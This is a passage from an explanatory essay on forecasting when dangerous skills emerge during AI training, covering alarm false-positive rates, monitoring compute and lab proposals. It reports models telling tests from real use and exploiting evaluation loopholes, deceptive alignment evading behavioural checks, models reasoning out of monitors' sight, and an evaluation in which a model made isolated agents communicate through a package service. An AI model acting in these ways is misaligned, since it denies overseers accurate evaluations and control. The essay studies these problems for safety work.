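However, Howe changed the training recipe between runs, while a frontier model goes through several kinds of training in succession. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining. An alarm calibrated on pretraining may not work in reinforcement learning, where skills may grow along a different curve, so a developer would need to recalibrate it for each stage.

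When a developer monitors many skills, most alarms can be false even if each alarm is fairly accurate. If none of 200 monitored skills will emerge and each alarm goes off wrongly in 5% of runs, a run will produce ten false alarms on average. If four of the 200 skills will emerge and the alarms catch 90% of them, the developer will get 3.6 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones on average, so only about a quarter of the alarms will be right.

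A follow-up test can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the alarm and its mistakes are unrelated to the alarm's, 3.2 correct alarms and 0.5 false ones remain, so almost nine in ten are right. If the same things fool both tests, the gain is smaller. OpenAI's monitoring already works in stages like this, with a light check on everything and a more intensive one on whatever the first flags. How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on how much each one disrupts training. A developer could easily accept ten extra tests in a run lasting months, but not ten pauses.

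Some signals also take a lot of compute. An LLC estimate requires a random walk of hundreds or thousands of steps from each checkpoint. If each step used as much data as a training step, a walk of 1,000 steps at each of 26 checkpoints would add 18% to the compute for a run as long as Pythia's 143,000 steps. OpenAI spends roughly the same proportion of its inference compute on monitoring, but 18% of an entire training run is a far larger amount. Smaller batches would reduce the compute needed, while repeating the walk for a steadier estimate would increase it. Measures of attention take far less compute because the model only has to read a few short test texts.

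A developer could also test the model more often instead of monitoring internal signals. This works for any skill with a good test, including skills without a known precursor, and it raises few false alarms. Testing usually detects a skill only after the model has acquired it. But in a run that lasts months, a daily test would find a new skill within a day, which may be soon enough if the model is isolated and the developer can stop training quickly.

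Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so direct tests could miss dangerous skills. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Measures of internal structure may avoid this problem because they do not depend on the model doing its best in a test, but nobody has shown that the signals found in the small experiments would still appear in a model that was hiding a skill.

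### Limits of principle

Forecasts would still have limits however much researchers learned about circuits. If training noise alone triggers a jump, forecasters can only estimate its probability, though it is unclear how often such jumps occur in practice.

A skill that nobody has thought of is a harder case. Every scored forecast of a skill starts by defining the event, such as a copy advantage of 2 nats at two measurements in a row. Without a definition, a forecaster has no arrival time to predict and can't measure lead time. A developer also can't build a blocked run without knowing what to block.

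A list of skills to watch for would probably not have included the behavior in the July incident. 日本時事新聞 reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's model wrote files to an internal service that stored software packages, using it as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The service became unstable and stopped, and OpenAI declared a security incident the next day. This happened in an evaluation of an existing model, so it was not a jump in training.

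The main response to not knowing which skill will emerge is to use signals that don't depend on naming one. Hennick and Corlouer, whose work Howe discusses, proposed regularly recording the loss on each of a fixed set of examples. Independent fluctuations don't suggest anything in particular, but if many of the losses start to rise and fall together, the network may be learning something those examples share, possibly before the average loss has moved. This takes little compute, since the model only has to process the examples. Hennick and Corlouer tried the method on four kinds of transition, but Howe points out that they reported no lead times or false-alarm rates.

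The choice of monitored texts limits what such a signal can detect. Suppose a skill matters for one text in 10,000 and the developer monitors 1,000 random texts. The chance that at least one of them is relevant is 9.5%, and the chance that at least two are, the minimum for seeing losses move together, is about 0.5%. The developer would need about 100,000 texts to expect ten relevant ones. Choosing texts likely to involve dangerous skills would help, but the developer would then need some idea of what those skills are.

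The alarm would also not identify the skill that was forming, much like the unexplained shift in Pythia's output near step 80,000. The developer could respond by saving the checkpoint, running a broad set of tests and letting people explore what the model does. That might uncover a skill nobody had thought to test for, but it would be detection rather than prediction, and the skill may still be too weak to find when the alarm sounds. Even in principle, no forecast can name a skill that nobody has imagined. Developers could in principle notice that something unfamiliar is forming, but current methods for doing so are poor.

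A frontier run can also produce a skill that no earlier model has had. Small pilots never acquire it, so they can't show what its precursor looks like or how long after the precursor the skill appears. More work on the pilots can't remove this limit for the first model with the skill, although later developers will have an example to study. Rules that hold across many skills would help. If the precursors of 50 different skills had all formed about five-sixths of the way to the skill, a developer could reasonably expect the same of the next one. So far, the evidence for this rule comes from only one skill, induction.

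### Proposals and priorities

In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) argues that developers should monitor training for the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it forms, instead of only auditing finished models. The review also cautions against relying on probes alone. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal signals to detect information, and it can succeed on information that the network never uses, or because the probe itself has learned the task. Researchers therefore need to test whether changing a promising signal affects the skill.

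Howe proposes that anyone who claims to monitor capabilities should have to include blocked runs in the evidence for their alarms, and notes that no public suite of models includes them. Adding them would be inexpensive for small models and would improve claims about early warning more than another new signal would.

OpenAI has proposed a much coarser measure, perplexity, for developers to share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary produced with AI assistance, the company wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds, and suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of 7.4 and 1.9 nats is 6.7.

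Some evidence supports this choice. Kendiukhov cites research in which pretraining loss predicted a model's skills better than its number of weights did. Perplexity also falls smoothly, so a developer can forecast with fair accuracy when a run will reach a given value. But sudden gains in individual skills don't show up in a smooth average, and crossing a perplexity threshold would show only that the model has entered a range where such gains are likely. The proposal does not specify exact thresholds.

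OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that frontier reinforcement learning runs should not continue without structured safety documentation. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls it an aspiration for now, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A scored forecast of the skills the next stage of training is likely to bring would be useful evidence in a safety case, and the lack of one is one reason a safety case is hard to make.

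The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to develop technical practices with the companies. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development.

The research teams best placed to build internal warning signals have been turning to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how networks function, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI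 has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team is therefore putting more effort into monitors that read internal activity directly, and into finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving problems that bear directly on safety (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

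This change could hinder early warning, because the warning signals with the best record so far came from reverse-engineering. Howe's alarm and Nanda and colleagues' progress measures both required someone to work out a circuit first. But the change could help too, because developers who already run monitors during training can add further signals to them and have staff who know how to respond to an alarm. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. This is the closest of the team's stated aims to forecasting, although it concerns how a model will behave more than when it will acquire a particular skill.
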